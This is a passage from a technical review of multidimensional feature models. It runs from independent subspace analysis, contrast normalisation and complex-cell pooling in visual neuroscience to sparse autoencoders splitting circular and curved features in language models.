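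No formula can remove the ambiguity of large movements between frames. If the grating with 0.1 cycles per pixel moves 8 pixels forwards, its phase changes by 288°, which is indistinguishable from the −72° produced by moving 2 pixels backwards. Coarser features can resolve this, because at 0.05 cycles per pixel the same two movements produce distinguishable phase changes of 144° and −36°. Cadieu and Olshausen therefore expect feedback from the second layer to help with such aliasing, although they suspect that aliasing in the films also produced some of the components they learned.

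### Transformations that need larger blocks

A complex coefficient has one phase, so each pair of images can represent only one continuous transformation of its pattern. Olshausen and colleagues stress that this need not be a shift, since the two images could be related in other ways. But the model restricts the possible transformations, because half a turn of phase always reverses the pattern's contrast and a full turn restores the original. A bar that varies between thin and thick would use only part of the range of phases, which conflicts with the assumption that all phases are equally likely.

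Group theory, the mathematics of transformations that can be combined and undone, helps to show when two dimensions are enough. Fiquet and Simoncelli call a subspace irreducible if a family of transformations maps it to itself and it cannot be decomposed further. Unlike the two statistical definitions of the word, this one involves no probability distribution. If the family is compact and the order of its transformations does not matter, the irreducible subspaces are single complex dimensions, or pairs of real ones. Horizontal and vertical shifts of an image whose opposite edges join up form such a family, so pairs suffice for both directions at once. Order does matter for rotations in three dimensions, and most of their irreducible subspaces have three, five or more dimensions.

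To allow larger blocks, Fiquet and Simoncelli replaced the complex product with a learned function. The function normalises a block's coefficients from the last two frames, forms linear combinations of them, squares these and combines the results linearly into a matrix. Multiplying the current coefficients by this matrix gives the prediction. The matrix is g by g for a block of g coefficients. A rotation by Δφ is the special case for a pair.

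### Structure in the phases of still images

The assumption that phases are uniformly distributed is only approximate for photographs. *Complex-Valued Independent Component Analysis of Natural Images* (Laparra, Gutmann and colleagues, 2011) applied complex ICA to Fourier-transformed images. This produced pairs of Gabor-like filters a quarter-cycle apart, but the phases were often far from uniformly distributed. A model that also estimated the phase distribution fitted the data better and produced differently shaped filters.

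A non-uniform phase distribution makes some directions in the plane more common than others, so the choice of axes inside a block is no longer arbitrary. The individual images in the pair therefore become at least partly meaningful.

Sharp edges also make the phases in different blocks depend on each other. In the Berkeley doctoral thesis *Probabilistic Models of Phase Variables for Visual Representation and Neural Dynamics*, Cadieu examined the relations between pairs of phases of oriented filters. These did not explain the alignment along long edges, so Cadieu added hidden variables that let the relations between phases vary across the image. The resulting model could generate long continuous edges. A linear layer for phase changes thus suits smooth motion, but the phase structure of a single image seems to need more complicated models.

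### Selectively invariant complex cells

Work on the model resumed at Berkeley in the 2020s. *A factorization model of V1 complex cells is selectively invariant* (Chuang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) describes units that each have two receptive fields, with amplitude and phase computed iteratively. In *A model of V1 complex cells based on factorizing amplitude and phase*, Chuang and Olshausen (2025) say they adapted the model from the 2012 paper.

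The new version learned from natural images without motion cues, and many of its filter pairs were still Gabor functions about a quarter-cycle apart. Learning such pairs therefore does not require slowly varying amplitudes, which agrees with ISA results on still photographs. Others represented transformations besides local translation, which gives some empirical support to the broader meaning of phase that Olshausen and colleagues allowed for in 2009.

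The units were insensitive to phase, but Chuang and colleagues found them more selective than the standard model of complex cells, which is why they call the invariance selective. Competition between dictionary vectors is a likely reason. Suppose a stimulus of amplitude 2 exactly matches one unit's pattern, and a second unit's closest pattern has an inner product of 0.6 with that pattern. An energy model takes the norm of each pair of filter outputs separately, so the second unit responds with 1.2. In sparse coding that minimises half the squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of amplitudes, the first unit has amplitude 1.9 and the second has zero. The first unit leaves so little of the stimulus unaccounted for that activating the second would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error.

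The inferred phases also showed clear dependencies, which the team thinks may serve as signals for later stages of processing. Chuang and Olshausen propose that the secondary visual cortex (V2) could build on patterns of both amplitude and phase, and that coordinated phase shifts could represent local deformations. Both publications are conference abstracts without measurements, and Olshausen's publication list includes no full paper on the model, so it is not known how much selectivity increased or what share of pairs represent other transformations.

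*Predictive and Invariant Representations via Motion and Form Factorization in Natural Scenes* (Yun et al., 2025) describes a related model, trained on natural videos, in which separate variables for form and motion multiply each other. After training, the form variables responded like complex cells and together stayed stable while an object persisted. The motion variables described how the population's activity changed, without being tied to particular objects.

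## Do natural images and real cells support the grouping?

ISA, topographic ICA and complex-valued sparse coding all learned filters that respond to one striped pattern at different phases. But researchers decided before learning started which coefficients belong together, so the result may reflect the model as much as the images. One test of the grouping is whether it improves the fit to photographs in a model that doesn't require it. Another is whether recorded cells combine filters in the same way.

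### The charge that ISA forces its pooling

Hashimoto (2003), in *Quadratic Forms in Natural Images*, left the pooling open. A quadratic form is a weighted sum of products of pairs of pixel values, and one can always rewrite it as

Q(x) = μ₁(v₁·x)² + μ₂(v₂·x)² + … + μₙ(vₙ·x)²

where the filters vₖ are at right angles. An energy-model cell has two equal positive weights μₖ and zeros elsewhere, while a squared simple cell has only one nonzero weight. ISA allows only forms with a fixed number of equal weights, such as two or four. As Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, describe the outcome, Hashimoto applied ICA to general quadratic forms and got squared simple cells. With the weights free, independence did not lead to pooling.

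Körding, Kayser and colleagues (2004) made a related objection in *How Are Complex Cell Properties Adapted to the Statistics of Natural Stimuli?* ISA requires the filters in a block to have uncorrelated outputs, and they argued that this effectively enforces the quarter-cycle offset. When they varied the phase difference between two Gabor filters, the stability of the summed energy over time peaked at a quarter cycle, but its sparseness did not.

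They then compared slowness and sparseness on film from a camera that a cat carried on its head through a forest. For slowness, they trained 100 energy-model units to change as little as possible between frames 40 milliseconds apart, while staying uncorrelated with one another. For sparseness, they ran Hyvärinen and Hoyer's ISA code on the same patches, with 24 blocks of four filters.

| Property | Recorded complex cells | Slowness | ISA |
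|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation tuning width | 56° | 38° | 37° |
| Frequency tuning index | 46.9 | 51.9 | 40.5 |
| Modulation by a moving grating | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Length of receptive field divided by width | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.73 |

ISA did about as well as slowness on the first two properties and clearly worse on the other two. Körding and colleagues concluded that only stability adequately explains complex cells.

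The modulation figures are hard to compare because modulation is measured differently for models and recorded cells. For the models, it is the difference between the largest and smallest response, divided by the mean. For the cells, it includes only fluctuation at the grating's own frequency, whereas energy-model units fluctuate at twice that frequency. If a model's response varies symmetrically about its mean, a modulation of 0.65 means the smallest response is about half the largest, and 0.41 means it is about two-thirds. Hyvärinen and Hoyer had found a ratio of two-thirds or more for most ISA blocks on photographs, so part of ISA's shortfall may come from the film or the small number of blocks.

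The orthogonality argument is also incomplete, because two filters can be uncorrelated by differing in orientation, frequency or position. The constraint alone does not explain why filters in an ISA block share all three and differ in phase. But the basic complaint is fair, since ISA with a block size of four returns blocks of four on any data.

### Letting the likelihood choose

Hyvärinen and Köster (2007) answered the complaint in *Complex Cell Pooling and the Statistics of Natural Images* with a likelihood in which the block size is a parameter. Blocks of one filter give ordinary ICA and larger blocks give ISA, so one can compare the two on the same patches.

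Such a comparison does not automatically favour grouping. Every density in the family integrates to one, and larger blocks leave fewer parameters to fit, because rotating the filters within a block does not change the likelihood. With n orthonormal filters in blocks of m, there are n(n − m)/2 parameters to fit. For 160 filters, this number falls from 12,720 in ICA to 10,240 with blocks of 32, and to zero if all the filters share one block.

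They also fitted the exponent used in pooling, replacing the block norm with the p-norm

‖S‖ₚ = (|s₁|^p + |s₂|^p + … + |sₘ|^p)^(1/p)

For coefficients of 3 and 4, the Lp norm is 7 at p = 1, 5 at p = 2 and 4.3 at p = 4. Rotating the pair to 5 and 0 gives a norm of 5 at every p, so p = 2 is the only value at which the norm does not depend on direction within the block. With p = 1 and the exponential density of ISA, the coefficients would be independent, and the model would reduce to ICA for any block size.

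The best exponent was 2, the squaring that Adelson and Bergen had chosen by hand. On patches of 24 by 24 pixels, blocks of 16 to 32 filters fitted better than ICA. Köster's doctoral thesis, *A Probabilistic Approach to the Primary Visual Cortex* (2009), which includes the study, adds that the best block size depended strongly on patch size and preprocessing but was always larger than one.

This result answers the objection that ISA would group filters in any data, because the comparison included ICA, which has no groups, and models with groups fitted photographs better. It is less clear from this result what a group is. Blocks of 16 or 32 filters are much larger than the quarter-cycle pair, and their size depended on how Hyvärinen and Köster treated contrast.

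### Contrast and the very large block

Without any adjustment for contrast, the best model for 8-by-8 patches put every filter into a single block. The density of a patch then depends only on its norm, so oriented filters fit just as well as any other orthonormal set, and no better.

Contrast varies so much within a photograph that the energies of almost every pair of filters are somewhat correlated. Köster gives the example of two filters with perpendicular orientations, which both respond strongly in textured regions. A single block accounts for all of these correlations.

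Contrast normalisation reduces this shared variation. Besides rescaling whole patches, researchers can divide each pixel by the contrast in a small neighbourhood around it, as Olshausen proposed. In the 2007 study, normalising over 16-by-16-pixel windows reduced the average energy correlation from about 0.22 to 0.07, and smaller blocks then became optimal.

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose that all the energy correlation comes from one contrast factor d that multiplies independent Gaussian coefficients, with d² averaging one and having variance v. The correlation between two energies is then

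r = v/(2 + 3v)

A correlation of 0.22 implies that the standard deviation of d² is 114% of its mean, and a correlation of 0.07 implies that it is 42%. So normalisation removes most, but not all, of the variation in contrast.

The remaining contrast variation could still favour large blocks. In this model, the energy of a block of m coefficients is a noisy measurement of d², with a relative error of √(2/m), which is 100% for a pair and 25% for a block of 32. A pair is too noisy to estimate a contrast factor that varies by 42% with much accuracy, but a block of 32 can estimate it fairly well and so gains likelihood, even if its filters have nothing else in common.

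### How much contrast explains

Sinz and Bethge, in *The Conjoint Effect of Divisive Normalization and Orientation Selectivity on Redundancy Reduction*, measured how much of the dependence in photographs is due to contrast. They built on Siwei Lyu and Eero Simoncelli's radial Gaussianization, which rescales each whitened patch so that its norm has the distribution that Gaussian data would have. If the whitened patches have a spherically symmetric density, the rescaled data are Gaussian and therefore independent along any axes. Because such a density has no preferred directions, filter shape plays no role in the method.

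Sinz and Bethge used the p-norm of the whole patch so that the choice of filters would matter. They fitted the distribution of the norm to 15-by-15 patches and compared three sets of whitened filters: oriented ICA filters, filters with a centre and an opposing surround like those of retinal cells, and equal-weight mixtures of all the ICA filters. For each set, they measured how much redundancy the model removed compared with raw pixels. The table gives each reduction as a percentage of the best model's.

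| Filters | Independent outputs | With contrast normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixtures of all ICA filters | 91.0% | 98.6% |
| Centre-surround | 92.9% | 99.3% |
| Oriented (ICA) | 94.2% | 100% |

Contrast normalisation with filters of no particular shape did better than the best filters without normalisation. Orienting the filters added 3.2 percentage points without normalisation and only 1.4 with it. The fitted rescaling came close to dividing by the norm, so doubling a patch's contrast would raise its rescaled coefficients by only 5 to 7%.

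But oriented filters remained the best choice, with a statistically significant advantage over centre-surround filters even with normalisation. When Sinz and Bethge optimised the filters together with the contrast model, starting from random filters, the results looked the same as ICA filters and fitted about equally well.

Köster accepts that a model of the patch norm fits small patches better than ICA does, but objects that it captures very little structure, since it amounts to fitting one histogram. This objection seems right if the aim is to find features. A model can achieve a higher likelihood by capturing any regularity in the data, and contrast is a large regularity that doesn't indicate which edges a patch contains.

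Normalisation also affects the learned features. Köster fitted a model that multiplies an ordinary ICA image, pixel by pixel, by a learned map of local contrast. The contrast maps became 16 round blobs that tiled the patch, much like the neighbourhoods researchers had been choosing by hand. The ICA filters kept their orientation and frequency but spread over a large part of the patch, as if the model had separated the stripes of a Gabor function from its envelope. Variations in contrast may therefore cause some of the localisation usually seen in ICA filters.

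A neuron's own normalisation cannot remove all of the shared variation either. In *What is the limit of redundancy reduction with divisive normalization?*, Sinz and Bethge (2013) prove that some dependence between the responses always remains when the rescaling saturates at high contrast, as it does in cortical models.

All this makes it unlikely that an edge needs 32 coefficients. In a complete basis, larger blocks also mean fewer features. A patch of 24 by 24 pixels has at most 576 filters, which make 288 pairs but only 18 blocks of 32. The best block size is probably a compromise between fitting truly multidimensional features and capturing the contrast that normalisation left behind. Köster and Hyvärinen's two-layer model learned small pools, which supports this reading, although Köster expects that pooling would be much less specific without contrast normalisation.

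### Slowness gives waves and sparseness gives edges

Körding's comparison seemed to favour slowness over sparseness, and several other studies had concluded that the two lead to much the same filters. *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning* (Lies, Häfner and Bethge, 2014) tested this with two models that differed only in their objective. Both applied 120 orthonormal filters, grouped into 60 blocks of two, to whitened patches of 121 pixels. ISA made the block norms sparse, while slow subspace analysis (SSA) made the block energies vary as slowly as possible.

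On sequences of shifted photographs, SSA learned pairs of sine waves that covered the whole patch, with nearly the same orientation and frequency but phases about a quarter cycle apart. When the images wrapped round at the edges, SSA recovered the Fourier basis to within numerical precision. The energy of each pair is then one entry of the image's power spectrum, which such shifts do not change. Rotating the patches instead gave waves that ran around the centre, and rescaling them gave patterns near the borders. On natural films, SSA's filters resembled those for shifts, while ISA gave the usual small edge-like patterns.

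In general, a cell with a small receptive field stops responding when a pattern moves out of it, so a response that changes slowly requires a large field. In the earlier example of a grating under a bell-shaped envelope, the amplitude fell to 37% after a shift of 10 pixels. With an envelope twice as wide, it would have fallen only to 78%. Sparseness favors small fields, because a cell that responds in only one place is active less often.

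Lies and colleagues point out that earlier studies missed this because they looked mainly at low-frequency filters. Only a cycle or two of a low-frequency wave fits into a small patch, so a global wave and a local edge look alike. Reducing the dimensions with principal components makes them even harder to tell apart, because it discards the high frequencies first. Körding and colleagues also multiplied every patch by a bell-shaped window, which they acknowledged could have influenced the shape of the receptive fields. They reported localised, roughly round fields without the window, but did not show those data. Berkes and Wiskott expected the optimal stimuli of their slow units to grow with the patch, because nothing in the algorithm sets an absolute size.

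One result seems to contradict all this. Hurri and Hyvärinen, in *Temporal Coherence, Natural Image Sequences, and the Visual Cortex*, learned small, oriented filters from films by maximising the coherence of each filter's response strength over time,

E[g(y(t))·g(y(t − Δt))]

where y is the filter's output, with variance one, and g is a measure of strength such as the square. If the statistics do not change over time, this expression equals

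E[g(y)²] − ½·E[(g(y(t)) − g(y(t − Δt)))²]

The first term rewards occasional large responses, and the second penalises fast changes. When g is the square, the first term is the fourth moment, on which kurtosis is based. So the objective contains a sparseness term, which probably explains the small filters. Körding and colleagues had also noted that the objective favours both stability and sparseness. Hurri and Hyvärinen, however, regard temporal coherence as an alternative to sparse coding and ran control experiments to distinguish the two.

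Their second model is more relevant to grouping. It predicts the absolute outputs of all the filters from those in the previous frame,

|y(t)| = M·|y(t − Δt)| + noise

and learns the matrix M along with the filters. Large entries in M linked filters with similar orientations and nearby positions. The model has no blocks, so this is further evidence that the grouping is present in natural films.

Lies and colleagues combined the slowness and sparseness objectives and found a weighting at which the filters achieved more than 80% of the best possible gain in each. These filters looked much like those of ISA. When a model mixes the two objectives, its filters can therefore look realistic almost entirely because of sparseness, even if slowness has a large weight.

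In complex cells, a quarter-cycle pair is therefore poor evidence for either slowness or sparseness, because both produce it when the blocks have two filters. The envelope is more informative, because pure slowness predicts many cycles and recorded complex cells rarely have them. Lies and colleagues conclude that the cells are not fully optimised for slowness, though it may still play some part. They also cite recordings in which responses became less sparse as animals developed, which is unexpected if development is supposed to increase sparseness.

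Körding and colleagues suggested that rearing young animals under strobe light could help to show whether complex cells depend on smooth motion to develop. If they do, flashes at around 10 per second should disrupt the development of complex cells and leave simple cells intact.

### Pooling without squaring

ISA has a biological weakness at any block size because squaring turns a strong negative output into a strong positive one, which a single neuron cannot do. Hosoya and Hyvärinen (2016), in *Learning Visual Spatial Pooling by Strong PCA Dimension Reduction*, looked for a rule that works with half-rectified outputs, max(0, s), in which negative values become zero.

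One cannot simply put half-rectification into ISA. The objective would no longer measure sparseness, and the algorithm could lower its penalty by choosing filters whose outputs are usually negative. They therefore separated the two steps. They learned 192 filters with ordinary ICA, half-rectified the outputs, and found the principal components of the result. Keeping only the leading K components gives a pooling matrix

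P = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ + … + e_K e_Kᵀ

where each e is one component, written as a column of weights on the 192 filters. Each row of P is a model complex cell.

This works because of the half-rectification. ICA outputs are uncorrelated, so their principal components contain no information about grouping, and the pooling disappeared when the team left out the rectification. Half-rectification can be written as max(0, s) = (|s| + s)/2, so if two outputs have independent random signs, the covariance of their half-rectified values is a quarter of the covariance of their absolute values. Half-rectification therefore turns part of the energy correlation into ordinary correlation, which PCA can detect.

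With K = 24, the rows of P combined filters with similar orientations and nearby positions. The pooled units were less sensitive to phase than single filters, and all of them passed the usual grating test for a complex cell, but few were completely insensitive to phase. Replacing half-rectification with the absolute value made them almost completely insensitive. The half-rectified version matched the peak of the distribution in older monkey recordings that Hosoya and Hyvärinen replotted, although the real cells varied more.

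So the grouping does not depend on squaring or on ISA's particular density. But the size of the pools depends on how many components the researcher keeps. Keeping 48 gave smaller pools than keeping 12. The team also derived a softer cutoff by treating fine structure as noise of variance σ². It multiplies a component of variance d by 1 − σ²/d, or by zero if d is below σ², so a component with four times the noise variance keeps 75% of its strength. The researcher must still choose σ², which sets the size of the pools.

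The slowness objective does not require full squaring either. Körding and colleagues repeated their simulation with eight filters per unit, half-rectifying and then squaring each filter's output, and again got units with about as little modulation as recorded cells.

### How many filters a complex cell combines

Experimenters can count the filters in a real cell using spike-triggered covariance. They show the cell random patterns, collect those that came just before a spike, and compare their variance in each direction with the variance of all the patterns. Directions with higher variance excite the cell whether the pattern's component along them is positive or negative, and directions with lower variance suppress it.

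If the stimulus is Gaussian noise with variance one and a cell's firing rate is the sum of m squared filter outputs, the stimulus variance before a spike is 1 + 2/m along each filter. This gives 3 for one filter, 2 for a quarter-cycle pair and 1.06 for a pool of 32. Large pools are therefore hard to detect, and a filter count from a short recording is best treated as a minimum. If the variances are equal, the method finds the subspace but not the filters that span it. The same ambiguity exists within an ISA block.

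Touryan, Lau and Dan (2002), in *Isolation of Relevant Visual Features from Random Stimuli for Cortical Complex Cells*, applied a method of this kind to complex cells in cats, using random bars. Each cell had a small number of relevant patterns. Each pattern could excite the cell alone, and their effects added when combined, as the energy model assumes. The remaining patterns hardly drove the cell but divisively reduced its response to the relevant ones.

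In *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005) report that describing both simple and complex cells in monkeys required more than the one or two filters of the standard models. Many of the extra filters were suppressive, and these mainly divided the response. An ISA block cannot represent suppressive filters, because every squared output adds to the norm. The division resembles contrast normalisation, which the image models had to apply as a separate step.

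Real cells still have far fewer significant directions than slowness predicts. Lies and colleagues trained slow units on general quadratic forms in 100 dimensions, simulated their spikes and analysed them in the same way as spikes from real cells. On average, about 80 of the 100 directions were significant, compared with only a few in data from 130 cells in monkey visual cortex. The researchers infer that real cells are less invariant than slowness would make them. The low counts also make it harder to interpret the blocks of 32 favoured by likelihood as descriptions of single complex cells.

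Slow units do have one advantage over ISA blocks, which is that stimuli can inhibit them. The quadratic forms that Berkes and Wiskott learned could have negative weights, and some of their units were inhibited by patterns at other orientations or by bars that were too long, as some real complex cells are. A model that only adds squared outputs, as ISA does, cannot show this inhibition.

Recordings from complex cells support the squaring reasonably well. Lau, Stanley and Dan (2002) fitted a two-layer network to such recordings and, as Berkes and Wiskott report, found that a filter's contribution to the response grew as a power of its output, with a mean exponent of 2.3 ± 1.1. The mean is close to the 2 that Hyvärinen and Köster got from photographs, but the spread is so wide that many individual cells must differ from it.

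Later work tried to recover the filters themselves. In *A Convolutional Subunit Model for Neuronal Responses in Macaque V1*, Vintch, Movshon and Simoncelli (2015) assumed that a cell sums the rectified outputs of identical filters at different positions, with up to two such sets per cell. Their model predicted responses better than three alternatives and covered both simple and complex cells. In this model, invariance comes from weighted pooling over position. Shifting a filter by much less than the width of its envelope is nearly the same as changing its phase, but a pool of filters at many positions can span more dimensions than a pair of filters.

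### One population or two

The grouped models have a layer of filters and a layer of pooled outputs, which matches the division into simple and complex cells. Physiologists classify these cells by showing them a drifting grating and dividing the response's fluctuation at the grating's frequency by the mean response. The distribution of this ratio across cells has two peaks, one for each type. Mechler and Ringach argued in *On the Classification of Simple and Complex Cells* (2002) that the two peaks don't prove there are two classes, because the way neurons fire can produce them from a single continuous population.

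A neuron fires only when its membrane potential exceeds a threshold. Suppose the potential averages 1 and swings 0.5 above and below that as the stripes pass. With a threshold of 0, the ratio of fluctuation to mean in the firing rate is 0.5, and the cell counts as complex. With a threshold of 0.5, the ratio is 1.0, on the border between complex and simple. A threshold of 1 cuts off half of each cycle and raises the ratio to 1.57, so a cell with the same input counts as simple. The ratio cannot exceed 2, so high values bunch up near that limit.

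Priebe, Mechler and colleagues (2004) recorded from cells in cats and found that the distribution of modulation ratios had one peak when computed from membrane potentials, but two when computed from the firing rates of the same population. That is good evidence for a continuum of inputs, though it does not show that every cell has the same wiring. If inputs do form a continuum, partial phase invariance is normal, so the ISA blocks that stayed somewhat selective for phase and the half-rectified pools of Hosoya and Hyvärinen need not count as failed complex cells.

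*Bipartite Invariance in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (Ding et al., 2023) found invariance in only part of the receptive field. Ding and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the responses of cells in mice, used it to generate sets of very different images that should all excite a given cell, and confirmed the predictions in the animals. The cell responded to a texture at any phase in one part of its receptive field, but only to a fixed pattern in the other. A single block norm cannot describe such a cell, because the norm treats every direction in the subspace alike. Describing the cell would take at least one block for the texture and a separate signed coefficient for the fixed pattern.

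## What one-direction dictionaries do to a multidimensional feature

Interpretability researchers can test whether a language model computes with a two-dimensional feature by setting its activations to any value and watching how the output changes, whereas physiologists have to infer a cell's subspace from its spikes. But most sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give each dictionary vector its own non-negative coefficient, which tends to split a two-dimensional feature across several vectors.

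### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues looked for multidimensional features in SAE dictionaries for two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They sorted the dictionary vectors into clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and scored the resulting points with the separability and mixture indices. Out of 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the one for days of the week ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th, and months 28th. In each of these clusters, the points formed a circle in calendar order. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the cluster was active. The circle's radius grew with this strength, so the full shape was closer to a cone, which needs three dimensions.

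To find out whether models use the circles, the team gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Of 144 similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

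For the two stronger models, the team trained a linear probe that maps the activation at the day's name to a point on a unit circle. They then moved this point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the angle determined which day Mistral favoured. A plane taken from the SAE cluster at layer 8 worked nearly as well at that layer as the probe trained there. It also worked much better at layer 6, where the layer 8 probe had almost no effect.

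These experiments are good evidence that the models use the plane, but they do not show that every position on the circle has a meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

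Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle at a constant speed, starting at layer 2. Activations in later layers and the output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. Sentences that hedged between two days moved the activation towards the centre and left it close to the line for one of the two days. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. Part of the step pattern comes from the output scores for the day names. The team also cautions that researchers do not yet fully understand why some regions of activation space are insensitive to small changes.

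If the team is right, weekdays are a poor test case for one-direction dictionaries. With one vector per day, a dictionary could describe each of the seven states with a single active coefficient, whose size could represent the distance from the centre. A quantity that varies continuously is a harder test.

### Sums of curved pieces

Bhalla and colleagues studied several such quantities in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Colours, prompted with about 900 hex codes, lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness along it. Years formed a helix, and temperatures and ages each lay along a line. When the team moved the activation in small steps between the average positions of neighbouring values, the probabilities of words such as "cold" and "warm" changed smoothly. This supports a causal role for the structures. It is weaker evidence that they are continuous, because Gupta and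 colleagues found that steering along the same weekday circle produces smooth changes when done near the output but stepwise changes when done early in the network.

To analyse what an SAE does with these shapes, Bhalla and colleagues define an additive mixture of manifolds. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle or a sphere. Each activation is a sum of points from a few of them:

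x = Σᵢ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few manifolds i that are active

Here mᵢ is a position on manifold i, and the function fᵢ maps it into activation space. Manifold i lies in a flat subspace of kᵢ dimensions, which may be shifted away from the origin. The model resembles Cardoso's sum of block components, but it requires that few blocks are active and that the coefficients within a block stay on a curve or surface, and it does not require the blocks to be independent. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the usual SAE assumption of one direction and one non-negative coefficient per feature. The team uses the mixture as a working model without claiming that real networks satisfy it.

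### Splitting a circle

The simplest curved case is a circle of radius one centred on the origin. Suppose the dictionary contains N unit vectors spaced evenly around it, and only one coefficient may be active. If a point is at angle θ from the nearest vector, the best coefficient is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of

1 − cos²θ = sin²θ

The error is largest halfway between two neighboring vectors, where θ is 180°/N. With 8 vectors, the squared error there is about 0.15. Doubling N cuts it roughly fourfold, but no finite number of vectors brings it to zero. Two perpendicular vectors with signed coefficients reconstruct every point exactly, using cos φ and sin φ as the coefficients for a point at angle φ.

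An SAE can also reach zero error by activating the two vectors on either side of the point. Its penalty then depends on the sum of their coefficients, which reaches a maximum of 1/cos(180°/N) when the point is halfway between the two vectors.

| Vectors on the circle | Worst squared error, one active | Average squared error, one active | Largest coefficient sum, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1.41 |
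| 8 | 0.15 | 0.050 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.013 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 1.005 |

The values in every column fall as the dictionary gets larger, so an SAE benefits from adding vectors to the circle whether training limits the number of active coefficients or penalises their sum. Engels and colleagues similarly argue that the dictionary is likely to learn many vectors in the plane, because two vectors that span it would both have to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The number it learns depends on what else it could use the vectors for, since extra vectors are more useful for a common feature than for a rare one.

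Covering a feature this way takes many more vectors as its dimension grows. To keep the worst squared error at 0.15 with one active coefficient, a circle needs 8 vectors. Comparing areas shows that a sphere in three dimensions needs at least 27, and a sphere in four dimensions at least 81.

When a dictionary has too few vectors to cover a feature, the feature can disappear from the code instead of splitting. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse an activation that combines a fixed cue along one direction with Gaussian variation spread over many others, using an ideal dictionary with one perpendicular vector for each direction. The ordinary sparsity penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. Spreading the same variation over more directions makes each coefficient smaller,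 and Ma and colleagues prove an upper bound on the surviving energy that falls exponentially with the number of directions.

If the penalty shrinks each coefficient by 0.25 and the variation has a total energy of one, about 15% of that energy survives when the variation covers 16 directions, and about 1% when it covers 64. A cue of size one keeps 56% of its energy. If the penalty applied to the norm of the whole block, as in ISA, the variation would also keep about 56%, whether it covered 16 directions or 64. This analysis is deliberately simple, and its fixed dictionary cannot add vectors to cover common patterns of variation. But it shows that a perfect dictionary would not be enough to preserve a feature of many dimensions.

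### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold that lies in k dimensions. In capture, one fixed set of at most k dictionary vectors reconstructs every point to within a chosen error. In shattering, each vector covers its own region and is mostly inactive elsewhere, like the 8 vectors around the circle when only one may be active. Dilution also uses many more than k vectors, but several are active at each point and their regions overlap heavily. The team calls both shattering and dilution forms of tiling. All three can have a low reconstruction error, so the error alone is not enough to tell them apart.

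Their recovery theorem gives conditions for capture:

- The dictionary contains k vectors that span the manifold's subspace.
- The inner product of any two dictionary vectors, ignoring its sign, is at most μ, where μ < 1/(2k − 1).
- The SAE reconstructs every point of the manifold with an error of at most λ.

An idealised decoder that uses this dictionary then captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ.

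For a circle, k is 2 and the limit on μ is 1/3, so any two vectors in the dictionary must be more than 70° apart. If eight vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, neighboring vectors are only 45° apart, with an inner product of 0.71. The theorem therefore excludes finely tiled circles by assumption and does not explain why training would avoid them.

The idealised decoder selects vectors one at a time and refits signed coefficients after each choice, whereas an SAE's encoder computes non-negative coefficients in a single pass. With non-negative coefficients, two vectors can reach only the part of a centred circle that lies between them. A constant offset in the reconstruction solves this if every input contains the circle, but if the circle is usually absent, both coefficients must be active on most inputs just to cancel the offset. Three vectors can surround a cone like the one Engels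 and colleagues describe and reach every point on it with non-negative coefficients. But if the cone's sides are at 45° to its axis, the coefficients add up to 58% more than with a single vector pointing straight at the data, so splitting still reduces the penalty.

The team tested the three regimes on artificial data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, embedded at random in 128 dimensions. Each input was the sum of points from four of these manifolds. They trained SAEs with 512 dictionary vectors that kept between 3 and 25 coefficients active. To measure capture, they selected a few dictionary vectors for each manifold, about as many as its dimension, and checked how well these alone reconstructed its part of the input. The score peaked at around 4 active coefficients, because unrelated manifolds shared vectors when fewer were active and many redundant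 vectors were active at each point when there were more.

Capture is probably incomplete even at that peak, because four of these manifolds together occupy 10.5 dimensions on average and 4 coefficients cannot represent them all exactly. The benchmark is also less crowded than a language model is thought to be. The subspaces of all 48 manifolds have 126 dimensions in total, just below the 128 available.

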